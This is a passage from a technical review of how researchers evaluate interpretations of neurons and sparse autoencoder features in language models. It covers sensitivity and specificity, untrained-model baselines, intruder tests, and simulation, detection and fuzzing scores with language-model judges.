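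To find out how common this was, the team annotated sets of ten sentences, each set from a single source. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of all 768 numbers), and the rest contained sentences chosen at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing its source but not whether its sentences had been chosen at random.

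| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest score on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The gap between 80 and 14 per cent means that annotators were mostly not imagining the patterns, although some saw them more readily than others. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per set, while another found 1.6. But the patterns depended on the source. The team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four sources, whereas a neuron with a single stable theme would have one.

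That average is rough because only five of the 25 neuron sets come from Quora, so at most five neurons can have been judged on all four sources. Two annotators could also name different patterns in the same ten sentences, which would raise the count even if the source made no difference. Neuron 221 is better evidence than the average because anyone can read its sentences and see that the themes are unrelated.

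The top sentences for random directions had a pattern as often as those for neurons did, even though training gives a random direction no special role. A clear theme in a unit's ten top sentences is therefore very weak evidence that the unit is a meaningful part of the model.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences get similar vectors, so the sentences farthest out in any direction are often close neighbours with a topic in common. Each source also occupies its own region of the space. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's source from its vector with high accuracy. The sentences farthest out in the same direction are therefore a different group of neighbours in each source.

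Some patterns did hold across sources. The team sorted the sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. For 1.9 per cent of neuron-word pairs, it did so in all four sources, which would almost never happen by chance. So BERT's neurons do seem to carry some general information. Looking at the ten top sentences is a poor way to find it, because each sentence has many properties and the viewer notices whichever ones the ten happen to share.

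These were ordinary neurons, and researchers developed SAE features partly to avoid such mixtures, so the figure of 2.5 should not be applied to an SAE dashboard. But a dashboard has the same basic problem if its examples come from a single kind of text, because they cannot show what activates the feature in other kinds. Adding examples from a second or third collection takes little extra work.

### Texts that should activate a feature and do not

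"Questions about song meanings" has low specificity as a description of neuron 221, since other texts activate the neuron too. A viewer could in principle notice this by looking at more activating examples. Low sensitivity is harder to notice, because the evidence consists of texts that fit the description but don't activate the neuron.

If a feature does not fire on a text that fits its description, the description may be too broad, or the feature may have gaps that no reasonable description would predict. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* distinguishes these two cases by not using a description. For each feature, the team took the ten snippets that activated it most strongly and sampled five more, favouring higher activations. They gave all 15 to the language model GPT-4.1-mini and asked for ten new texts that kept whatever the snippets had in common and varied only as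 much as the snippets did. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on the model Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. The usual measure is an automated interpretability score, and 1,347 features had a very good score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6 per cent) fired on no more than half of their new texts, and 23 (2 per cent) on no more than a fifth.

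A feature's failure to fire on a new text counts against it only if the text resembles the examples that activate the feature, so the team had people check the resemblance. For each of 102 items, an annotator saw several activating examples and one other text, and rated that text "indistinguishable" from the examples, "closely related", "weakly related" or "unrelated". All the items were for features with high automated scores, and the annotators did not know where the other text came from.

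| Source of the further text | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written for this feature, but did not activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable", one text "unrelated" |
| A real activating example | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Written for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The sample is small, so the difference between 79 and 83 per cent has a margin of error of about 18 points, and at least one annotator was also an author. But the conclusion would change only if the ratings were badly wrong. The annotators looked at texts on which the feature had not fired, and in about four cases out of five they saw no difference from texts on which it had. They were judging resemblance, not predicting activation, but a viewer who predicts activation from resemblance, as is natural with a page of examples, would get most of these texts wrong.

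The 6 per cent figure may well be too low for SAE features in general. The team started with 10,000 features and kept 2,061. They dropped features with fewer than 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens, and features that often stopped firing when they cut the surrounding text to a short snippet. The sample therefore mostly excludes rare features and features that depend on long contexts, and nobody knows how sensitive those are.

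A feature with such gaps can easily score above 0.9 because of how the usual automated test is designed. In the version that *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses, a language model judge reads a description of the feature and says which of 100 texts activate it. Half of the texts activate the feature, and the other half are random texts that do not. Suppose "sports statistics" fits 500 of the 10,000 snippets in the earlier example, and the feature fires on 200 of those 500 and on nothing else, so its sensitivity is 0.40. The judge will classify all 50 activating texts correctly. Only about 3 per cent of the texts that do not activate the feature fit the description, so the judge will make one or two mistakes among the other 50 and score about 98 per cent. A test like this catches a description that is too narrow, but it barely lowers the score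 when the feature misses most of the texts that fit its description.

One known cause of such gaps is feature absorption, which *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, measures. Training rewards an SAE for using few features at a time. If the SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for a particular word that starts with S, it can use one fewer feature on that word by leaving the general one off. The general feature might then fire on 95 per cent of words that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5 per cent. A page of activating examples would show only words that start with S, so the viewer's description would fit every example, but the page would not show the words the feature misses.

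Larger SAEs seem to have more of these gaps. In the sensitivity study, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reworded texts on which a feature was active and checked whether the feature stayed active. As they enlarged their SAEs for GPT-2 and let more features be active at once, the rate at which relatively rare features stayed active fell from 0.650 to 0.585. The rate remained above 0.95 for features active at least half the time.

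The two studies disagree about the cause. Huang and colleagues varied the two settings separately and found that the number of simultaneously active features caused the problem, while the size of the SAE hardly mattered. The sensitivity study found that size mattered, and that at a given size, SAEs with more active features were slightly more sensitive. The studies used different models and different ways of producing new texts, so it is hard to say which result would hold for another SAE. A paraphrase is also a demanding test, because a feature for the word "rebounds" ought to switch off when someone rewrites the sentence without that word, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

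### Clear themes in untrained models

A description can have high specificity and high sensitivity and still mislead people about the model. The scrambled network in *Towards Monosemanticity* had already produced features with obvious themes. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models, on the same models before training, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size.

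A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE, then used the explanation to judge whether the marks on tokens in various texts were in the right place. In many settings, the randomised models scored about as well as the trained ones. For the largest model the results overlapped, while the gap was wider for the smallest models. Scores dropped almost to chance in a control that gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared.

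The control supports the idea that such themes come from words recurring in the text, since even an untrained network normally represents a word like "trainers" with the same input vector each time. One feature from an untrained model fired on "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical training devices and sports shoes. A person could correctly label this feature "the word *trainers*", but would be wrong to conclude that the untrained model had learned a concept.

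No people took part in the study, so it does not show that people would be wrong as often as the automated score was, and they might do better. For one feature in a randomised model, the language model's explanation was about people or bodies with authority over something. The feature's three top examples were about the Starkville symphony orchestra, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark, and most people would spot "Stark" within seconds. In the *Towards Monosemanticity* ratings, the human rater preferred the trained model's features to the scrambled model's, although his rubric favoured them.

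Heap and colleagues state explicitly that their result does not mean SAEs find nothing in trained models. They measured how many different tokens activate each feature. In the trained models, later layers had more features that responded to a wide range of tokens, and some of these still had accurate explanations. In the randomised models, features at every depth responded to little more than a single word. A theme that covers many different words is therefore better evidence of learning than one that comes down to a single word.

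Other teams have found similar results. *SAEBench* reports that SAEs for a trained Pythia model scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability than SAEs for an untrained one, but clearly higher on tests of whether single features pick out known concepts. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high automated scores for a randomly initialised GPT-2, but the features did not reappear when the researchers retrained the SAE from a different random start.

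Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. When they forced each feature's direction to stay fairly close to its random starting point, the average automated score was 0.88, against 0.90 for a normal SAE. A direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning, so this result is less damaging to SAEs than it may seem. When they fixed at random the weights that decide which texts activate each feature, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs.

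A stricter test is possible where people have already labelled the data. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses photographs with known contents and scores how well a feature matches a concept by F1, which combines the two probabilities defined above:

F1 = 2 × specificity × sensitivity / (specificity + sensitivity)

For "basketball" in the earlier example, F1 is 0.48. Trained SAEs clearly score higher than an untrained one on this measure. But someone has to choose and label the concepts beforehand, so the test is little help in evaluating a feature that responds to something nobody labelled.

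### What sampling from the whole range repairs

Researchers might address much of this by showing examples from the whole activation range, as Bricken and colleagues did after the trouble with the SoLU ratings. The "basketball" viewer would then see cricket scorecards and election counts too, and would have to widen her description or give it up. More varied examples also share fewer properties, which makes it easier to tell which property activates the feature.

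This improves specificity, provided the viewer remembers how common each level of activation is. Suppose a page shows ten strong examples that all fit the description and ten weak ones, of which five fit. It looks as if 75 per cent of the feature's activations fit. But if nine activations in ten are weak, the true figure is 55 per cent. Equal intervals are good for showing what weak activations look like, but viewers also need a histogram to judge how much the weak activations matter.

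Sampling from the whole range does not help a viewer judge sensitivity, however, because every example on the page still activates the feature. Adding random texts that do not activate it helps very little. In the example where "sports statistics" has a sensitivity of 0.40, only 300 of the 9,800 snippets that do not activate the feature fit the description, so a viewer who read 20 of them would see fewer than one such snippet on average. To judge sensitivity, someone has to find texts that fit the description, by searching a large collection or writing new ones, and check whether the feature fires on them.

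Sampling examples at every level of activation also doesn't help if they all come from the same kind of text. Someone who sampled neuron 221 this way, but only on Quora, would never see a sentence from a novel. And a feature that fires on the word "trainers" can have the same theme from its weakest activation to its strongest, whether or not the model has been trained.

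## Telling a feature's examples from an intruder

In most of the human studies so far, someone had to put a feature's pattern into words. But people can often recognise a pattern they cannot describe. Most English speakers notice that "a red big barn" sounds wrong, but few could state the rule for adjective order. Similarly, someone who has seen a feature's examples may be able to tell which other texts activate it without being able to say why.

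Paulo and Belrose, whose test relies on this ability, leave descriptions out for two reasons. First, a feature might have a consistent pattern that no short phrase captures. Second, a score based on a written description depends partly on the writer, usually a language model, and so on how many examples that model sees and how researchers word its instructions. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied such choices for four automated scores and two language models, and concluded that the scores do not reflect stable properties of the features.

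### Odd words in a list

The alternative test comes from research on topic models, which are programs that find themes in a collection of documents by looking for words that tend to occur together. Researchers would read a topic's most probable words and decide what the topic was about, much as they now read a feature's top activating examples. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested whether such topics make sense to people, using a task they called word intrusion. They took a topic's five most probable words and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. They shuffled the six words and asked people which one did not belong. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people choose "apple". When the five topic words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and one guess in six is right. Each topic's score, its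 model precision, is a simple share:

model precision = participants who chose the intruder / all participants

Eight workers on Mechanical Turk answered each question. One topic's own words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder. The topic therefore scored at most 1/8, below the 1/6 expected from guessing. The score was low because the workers saw a political theme that the model's list did not follow, not because they were confused.

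The choice of intruder also affects the score. The topic model that usually predicted unseen documents best had the least coherent topics by this measure. Chang and colleagues suggest that this may be because its topics are related to each other, so an intruder from one topic can nearly fit another. If so, the model scored low partly because its questions were harder. The instructions also affect the score. Chang and colleagues told participants to attend to the meanings of words and not to grammar or spelling, so a feature for words that start with S would score badly.

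Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2018), in *SPINE*, used the test on something much closer to an SAE feature. They took two published sets of word vectors, GloVe and word2vec, which represent each word as 300 numbers, and trained a sparse autoencoder to convert each vector into 1,000 numbers, few of them active for any one word. For each position tested, workers saw the four words with the highest values there and an intruder from the bottom half of the ranking. Three workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. The study covered 300 positions for each kind of vector, including vectors from SPOWV, an earlier method of making word vectors sparse.

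| Word vectors | Majority answer was the intruder | All three workers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, original | 23% | 22% |
| GloVe, SPOWV | 28% | 21% |
| GloVe, SPINE | 68% | 47% |
| word2vec, original | 26% | 18% |
| word2vec, SPOWV | 42% | 28% |
| word2vec, SPINE | 75% | 48% |

Guessing would give 20 per cent in the middle column, so the original vectors were barely readable, while the SPINE vectors were mostly readable. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using an automatic measure of coherence but ran SPOWV with its authors' recommended settings. That favoured SPINE, but probably not by enough to explain gaps of 33 and 40 points.

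The last column shows that all three workers agreed on 22 per cent of the questions with the original GloVe vectors, compared with the 4 per cent expected if they had guessed independently. However, the majority answer was right hardly more often than chance. As with "taxis", the workers shared ideas about which word was odd, but those ideas had little to do with the vectors. Agreement between participants is therefore weak evidence that a feature has a pattern, unless someone also checks their answers against the model.

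### Four snippets and an intruder

Paulo and Belrose replaced the single words with passages, because many SAE features fire on several tokens in a passage. They trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. A question about one feature works like this:

1. The researchers sort the texts that activate the feature into ten deciles by strength of activation, and pick one decile at random.
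2. They draw four snippets of 32 tokens from that decile.
3. They draw an intruder, a snippet that activates some other feature but not this one.
4. They highlight the tokens on which the feature fires in the four snippets. In the intruder they highlight about the same number of tokens, chosen at random.
5. The participant sees all five snippets and picks the intruder. A guess has a 20 per cent chance of being right.

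The feature's score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the deciles.

For the invented sports-statistics feature, a question from a strong decile might show four basketball box scores and a line from a recipe, while one from a weak decile might show four election counts and a line from a recipe. A participant can pick out the recipe both times without realising that the questions are about the same feature. Because the feature's four snippets in each question come from a single decile, a feature can score highly even if its strong and weak activations have different themes.

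Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features, with about 10 to 20 questions per feature. They found the intruder 65 per cent of the time on average and 78 per cent in the highest deciles. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the features and below 30 per cent on one in seven. Their accuracy was up to 20 points lower in the weakest decile than in the strongest, but still clearly better than guessing.

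A later version appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, which lists it as *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations*. It extends the human test to 105 features, and the average is 64 per cent. Paulo and Belrose are still the only participants. The other three figures are unchanged. One caption still mentions 56 features, so Paulo and Belrose may not have recomputed those figures for the larger sample.

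### What 65 per cent means

Some of the correct answers must be lucky guesses. A standard correction subtracts the chance score and divides by the room above it:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

(0.65 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.56

If participants either recognised the intruder or guessed at random among all five snippets, they recognised it in 56 per cent of the questions, and in 73 per cent for the highest deciles. This correction for guessing matters most when comparing tests with different numbers of options. In a test with two options, such as the ones researchers use for image models, an accuracy of 65 per cent would give a corrected score of only 30 per cent.

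Real participants are rarely in one of these two states, though. Someone who can always rule out two of the snippets and then guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time and get a corrected score of 0.17, without ever recognising the intruder. The corrected score allows fairer comparisons between tests, but it is risky to read it as the share of cases that people understood.

Scores for single features are much less certain than the average. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. For a feature on which a participant would be right 65 per cent of the time in the long run, 10 questions give

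√(0.65 × 0.35 / 10) ≈ 0.15

so the 95 per cent margin is about 30 points either way. With 20 questions it is still about 21 points. Guessing also rescues some hopeless features. If a feature has no recognisable pattern, a participant will still get at least 3 out of 10 questions right about a third of the time, which keeps the feature out of the group below 30 per cent. The true share of unrecognisable features could therefore be higher than one in seven, although some slightly better features will have landed in that group through bad luck.

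The share of features that count as interpretable also depends heavily on the pass mark. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) used the same kind of test on SAE features from a model that predicts protein structures, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in place of human participants. Claude scored significantly above chance on 61 of the 141 features (43 per cent), but reached 50 per cent accuracy on only 17 (12 per cent).

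A feature can get a high score without having a single meaning. For example, if a feature has two unrelated themes that are equally common in every decile, a participant who can always tell whether two snippets share a theme could still score highly.

| Themes of the four activating snippets | Probability | Chance of finding the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 1/8 | 1 |
| Three of one, one of the other | 1/2 | 1/2 |
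| Two of each | 3/8 | 1 |

When there are two snippets of each theme, the intruder is the only one that doesn't match another, so the participant still finds it. Overall she is right 75 per cent of the time, which would fall to 56 per cent with three equally common themes. These are idealised cases, but they show that many features could be polysemantic even with an average score of 65 per cent. The features that scored above 80 per cent, a third of the total, are more likely to have one theme, at least within each decile.

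Paulo and Belrose also examined whether a feature's theme stays the same across deciles. They wrote questions in which all five snippets activated the feature and the intruder differed only in coming from another decile. If a feature is simply on or off and has one meaning, nobody should be able to find such an intruder. They gave the questions to a language model, Llama 3.1 70B. It found the intruder 51 per cent of the time when the other four snippets came from the highest decile and the intruder from the lowest. When the four snippets were weak and the intruder was strong, it was right only about 13 per cent of the time, tending to reject one of the weak snippets instead. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features have more than one meaning, are not simply on or off, or both. How people would do on these questions is unknown.

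### Agreement with Claude and between people

Paulo and Belrose also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet 50 questions about each feature. The features they found easy were mostly easy for Claude too, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.85 on the 56 features and 0.83 on the 105. For most features the human score was higher. They find this encouraging, because they would expect a model to score higher than people if it relied on patterns too convoluted for people to see.

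Practice might explain some of the human advantage. Paulo and Belrose saw each feature repeatedly, so they could learn what its examples looked like, although they shuffled the questions to make remembering harder. Claude had no memory of earlier questions. A rank correlation is unaffected by a constant gap between human and Claude scores, so Claude's scores are better for ranking features than for estimating how often a person would be right.

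This agreement depends on the model and the set-up. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, averaged only 27 per cent, and its scores tracked the human ones less closely. Jedryszek and Crook tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 20 deliberately easy features. It got 17 per cent of the questions right when they limited its answers to 16 tokens, and 97 per cent when they allowed 512.

On 40 features, the two human labellers' scores had a correlation of 0.87. Each feature had only three to five questions, so a single answer could move a score by 20 to 33 points. The labellers probably answered the same questions, because a correlation of 0.87 would be unlikely with that much noise if they had answered different ones. Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one labeller's and 0.69 with the other's, which is a large gap for two people who work on the same project.

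It is less clear how newcomers would do. Crowdworkers managed the word version in *SPINE*, and the 2025 study of concept discovery mentioned earlier also gave crowdworkers an intruder test. This suggests that the task needs no special training, but picking out "apple" takes only ordinary vocabulary, and SAE features can be much more technical.

### Clues in the highlighting

The random highlights in the intruder are the part of the design most likely to inflate the scores. Jedryszek and Crook measured this effect with snippets of 33 amino acids, each centred on the point where a feature fires most strongly, so the middle of a genuine snippet is always highlighted. When they highlighted the intruder at random, its middle usually had no highlight, and a rule that used only the positions of the highlights, ignoring the protein itself, found the intruder 80.4 per cent of the time. When they instead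 copied the positions from another genuine snippet of the same feature, the rule's success rate fell to 20.4 per cent, almost exactly chance.

Paulo and Belrose do not describe centring their snippets in this way, so the clue may be much weaker in their test. Another clue could remain, because features sometimes fire on several adjacent tokens, whereas random highlights are usually scattered. Someone who has answered hundreds of questions could easily learn to look for the scattered ones. Paulo and Belrose did not test how well a person would do from the highlights' positions alone.

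The highlighted words give real information about the feature, but they can make the test much easier than it looks. Jedryszek and Crook wrote a simple rule that compared only the amino acids highlighted in each snippet. The rule found the intruder 36 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for Claude. Of the 17 features that passed with Claude, 16 also passed with the rule. In 150 questions where the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid matched that of the genuine snippets, Claude did no better than guessing. Jedryszek and Crook had told Claude to start from the amino acids, which probably made it rely on them more.

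The equivalent for text would be a participant who reads only the highlighted words. With the sports-statistics feature, she could pick out the highlighted "oven" from four sets of numerals without reading about the match. A harder intruder would be "bake for 31 minutes" with the "31" highlighted, because she would have to notice what the numbers count. Jedryszek and Crook recommend matching intruders this way when researchers want to know whether a feature responds to context.

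Some indirect evidence indicates that highlighted words mattered to Paulo and Belrose too. They compared their own scores on the 56 features with two automated scores based on written descriptions. The correlation was 0.69 when the judge model saw highlighted tokens and decided whether they activate the feature, and 0.50 when it saw the text without highlights. The two automated scores also differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

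If recognition depends mainly on the highlighted words, the intruder will be very easy to spot for features that respond to a single word. Many features of the untrained networks that Heap and colleagues studied respond this way. When four snippets have "Stark" highlighted, the intruder is obvious whether or not the network has learned anything. Paulo and Belrose had no untrained model for comparison, so we can't tell from their 65 per cent how much of the recognisable pattern comes from training.

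### A score for the feature or for the view

The intruder test has no condition without the view, so it gives no figure for measured helpfulness. Such a condition would be hard to add because the activating snippets are both the view and the question, and without them participants would have nothing to compare the intruder with. In the image tests, researchers can remove the reference images because they are separate from the two images in the question. The 65 per cent is therefore evidence that a feature's examples usually have enough in common for an unrelated text to stand out, but a designer cannot use it to judge whether a page of examples helps anyone.

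Removing only the highlights would at least show what they contribute. To measure the value of the whole page, researchers would have to separate studying the page from answering questions. One group could read a feature's page, put it away and then judge new snippets one at a time, while another group judged the same snippets without seeing the page. The snippets could include near misses, such as the story about the basketball club's new arena.

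Repeating the test on a larger model would also help. Paulo and Belrose computed automated scores for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B, which has more than 60 times as many parameters as SmolLM2 135M, but people judged only features from the smaller model. If larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, as the SoLU study suggested, their features might be harder to recognise from four short snippets.

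## Predicting activations from a description, and using language models as judges

The intruder test needs no description, but people usually see an SAE feature with a short label. A reader who trusts the label will use it to guess what the feature does on other texts. Researchers can test this by giving her a label, such as "statistics in sports reports", and a new passage, then asking where the feature fires and how strongly. A wrong label lowers her score on this task, but it carried no penalty when she only rated how well a set of examples fit together.

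Few researchers have run this test on people. Most give the label to a language model and have it make the predictions, so much of the evidence is about whether a model is a fair substitute for a human judge.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used a test called simulation. One language model, the explainer, reads texts marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short explanation. Another, the simulator, sees only the explanation and some text, and predicts the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predictions p:

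r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

The bars show averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

Here are seven tokens from a match report, with the activations of the invented sports-statistics feature. A reader given the label "sports statistics" predicts the same value for the numerals and the nouns. Another reader, given the label "basketball", marks only the two words she associates with that sport.

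| | finished | with | 31 | points | and | 12 | rebounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Predicted from "sports statistics" | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Predicted from "basketball" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

For the first reader, the sum on top is 32.1 and the two sums below are 44.4 and 42.9, so r = 32.1/√(44.4 × 42.9) = 0.74. The second reader scores 0.97. The worse label scores higher because the sentence happens to be about basketball and the feature is weak on numerals. On a cricket scorecard the second reader would predict zero throughout and do badly, so a simulation score depends heavily on which texts are chosen. The score also ignores scale. The first reader would still score 0.74 if she had written 50 wherever she wrote 5, because correlation depends on where she predicts relatively strong activation, not on the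 exact values.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, think it matters more to know when a feature is active than how strongly. An SAE feature is typically inactive on more than 99.99 per cent of texts, so most of the variation in its activations is between zero and nonzero values. They therefore ask the same two kinds of yes-or-no question as Korznikov, Heap and their colleagues. A detection question is whether a whole passage activates the feature, and a fuzzing question is whether the right tokens are marked. In a fuzzing question on the match report, the marked tokens might be "points" and "rebounds", or "finished" and "with". Both readers above would answer either kind of question correctly.

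Yes-or-no questions also cost less than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, with Llama 70B as the judge, costs $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, compared with about $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation.

The three scores for a single label can differ widely, so a score means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. One feature in Gemma 2 9B has a label about verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the judge could check whether the marks fell on words like "is". It scored only 0.43 on detection, where guessing gives 0.50, because it hardly narrows down which passages contain such a verb. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, which required the judge to predict which parts of the address activate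 the feature. Across 800 labels, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection.

### Labels written by people and by models

Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write and score explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and hired contractors to write and evaluate some explanations for comparison. OpenAI's shorter post about the paper, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that GPT-4's explanations were worse than the human ones and that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons, under 1 per cent of the total, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI calls most of those neurons "not very interesting".

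Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability*, their class notes on the paper, that people preferred the explanations that scored higher. This result matters because one model might write an explanation that helps another predict activations but means nothing to a human reader. However, a preference does not show that people could predict activations from the explanation. Atkinson and Feucht also report that GPT-4 was a worse simulator than people, so some explanations with low scores might have scored higher if a person had predicted the activations.

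Much of the trouble probably came from the neurons themselves. Those in layer 10 had an average score of 0.147 on a mixture of top-activating and random texts. The team then searched for easily explained directions, each combining many neurons, and the average rose to 0.718. The search optimised for high scores, which inflates that average, but the result still shows that GPT-4 could write usable explanations when a direction was explainable.

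Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison between human and model labels using SAE features. A person wrote labels for 100 features, and Llama 3.1 70B was the judge. The table gives median scores.

| Source of the label | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
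| Random label | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

The human labels still score higher than the models' labels on simulation, the method behind the earlier result from Bills and colleagues. The middle half of the human labels' simulation scores runs from 0.32 to 0.39, compared with 0.28 to 0.32 for Llama 70B. On the yes-or-no tests, the human labels are no better than those of the larger models. People may be better at describing exactly which tokens matter, which does little to raise scores on the yes-or-no tests.

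However, the table ranks labels by how well a language model, Llama, can use them, and the ranking might be different for people. In the *Semantic Regexes* experiment, people misapplied several descriptions that the researchers had chosen for their accuracy.

The examples given to the explainer also affect the label. For a feature that fires on "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy", a label written from the strongest examples covered only buffers that separate or protect. It scored 0.74 on detection, while a label written from examples across the whole activation range scored 0.93. For a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest examples led to a clear label that scored 0.89, while examples from the full range led to a vague sentence about prepositions and articles that scored barely above chance. Sampling more widely can therefore correct a narrow label, but it can also keep the explainer from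 finding a clear pattern.

### High-scoring labels that predict badly

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-4 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They read each one strictly, to mean that the neuron activates on all the texts the explanation describes and on no others. To find texts that should activate the neuron but do not, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each one in a sentence. To find activations the explanation fails to predict, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fits the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95 per cent valid, and removed the rest.

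On average, the neurons fired on 64 per cent of the phrases that fit their explanations (sensitivity), and only 50 per cent of the tokens that activated the neurons fit (specificity). Huang and colleagues call these precision and recall respectively, because they treat the explanation as the prediction and the neuron's behaviour as the truth. The average F1 was 0.56, and it was zero when they paired explanations with neurons at random. The errors would surprise someone who relied on the labels. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for colour words fired on "violet" and "pink" but not "magenta".

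Huang and colleagues show how an explanation can score so well and still be wrong this often. The GPT-4 score uses ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label says "years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can only lower the score if "2001" turns up in one of the random excerpts. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the probability is

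1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

so the faulty label escapes 199 times out of 200. Detection with random counterexamples has the same weakness, as the earlier example with a sensitivity of 0.40 showed.

The test is harsh in that it counts any activation above zero, whereas GPT-4 wrote its explanations from the texts with the strongest activations. A neuron's faint responses to unrelated words therefore lower its explanation's specificity. Huang and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the GPT-4 score. But all 300 explanations had GPT-4 scores between 0.8 and 1, so the correlation cannot show whether an explanation that scores 0.8 is better than one that scores 0.2.

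Even a label that predicted every activation would not show that the model uses the neuron for what the label describes. Huang and colleagues tested whether it does by changing neurons' activations. For example, a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". The researchers run the model on a second prompt, such as "The year after 2000 is", and copy the activation of a neuron labelled "years" from that run into the first. If this neuron carries the year, the answer should change to "2001". They found no evidence that the neurons play the causal role their labels suggest. One likely reason is that the model spreads such information over many neurons. A simple classifier fitted to 16 neurons whose labels resembled the target label reached an F1 of 0.73, but one fitted to 16 random neurons reached 0.69.

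Bills and colleagues also used a causal measure, in which they replaced the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions while the model ran. The score is 1 if the model's outputs stay the same and 0 if the predictions work no better than the neuron's average activation. Because this takes a lot of compute, they mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. That finding is compatible with the intervention results, because good predictions can substitute for a neuron's activations even if swapping those activations between prompts would never change the model's answer.

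Paulo and colleagues describe the opposite case, a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words associated with reputation, although no simple description covers the texts that activate it. Its detection score is a mediocre 0.6. A reader tested on predicting its activations would seem to understand it poorly, even if she knew exactly what it does to the output.

### How closely a judge matches people

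To check their automated scores, Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels matched 700 passages, on a scale from 1 (the label is unrelated to the text) to 4 (it describes the activation of the tokens). Each label's average rating had a rank correlation of 0.69 with its fuzzing score, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. Two other scores, which take less compute and use no explicit answers from a judge, had correlations of only 0.34 and 0.32. With 81 labels, the order of the first three could easily be due to chance, though the gap between them and the other two probably isn't. People judged whether a label suited a passage rather than predicting activations, so they could give full marks to a label that is too broad, just as a rater did with "basketball".

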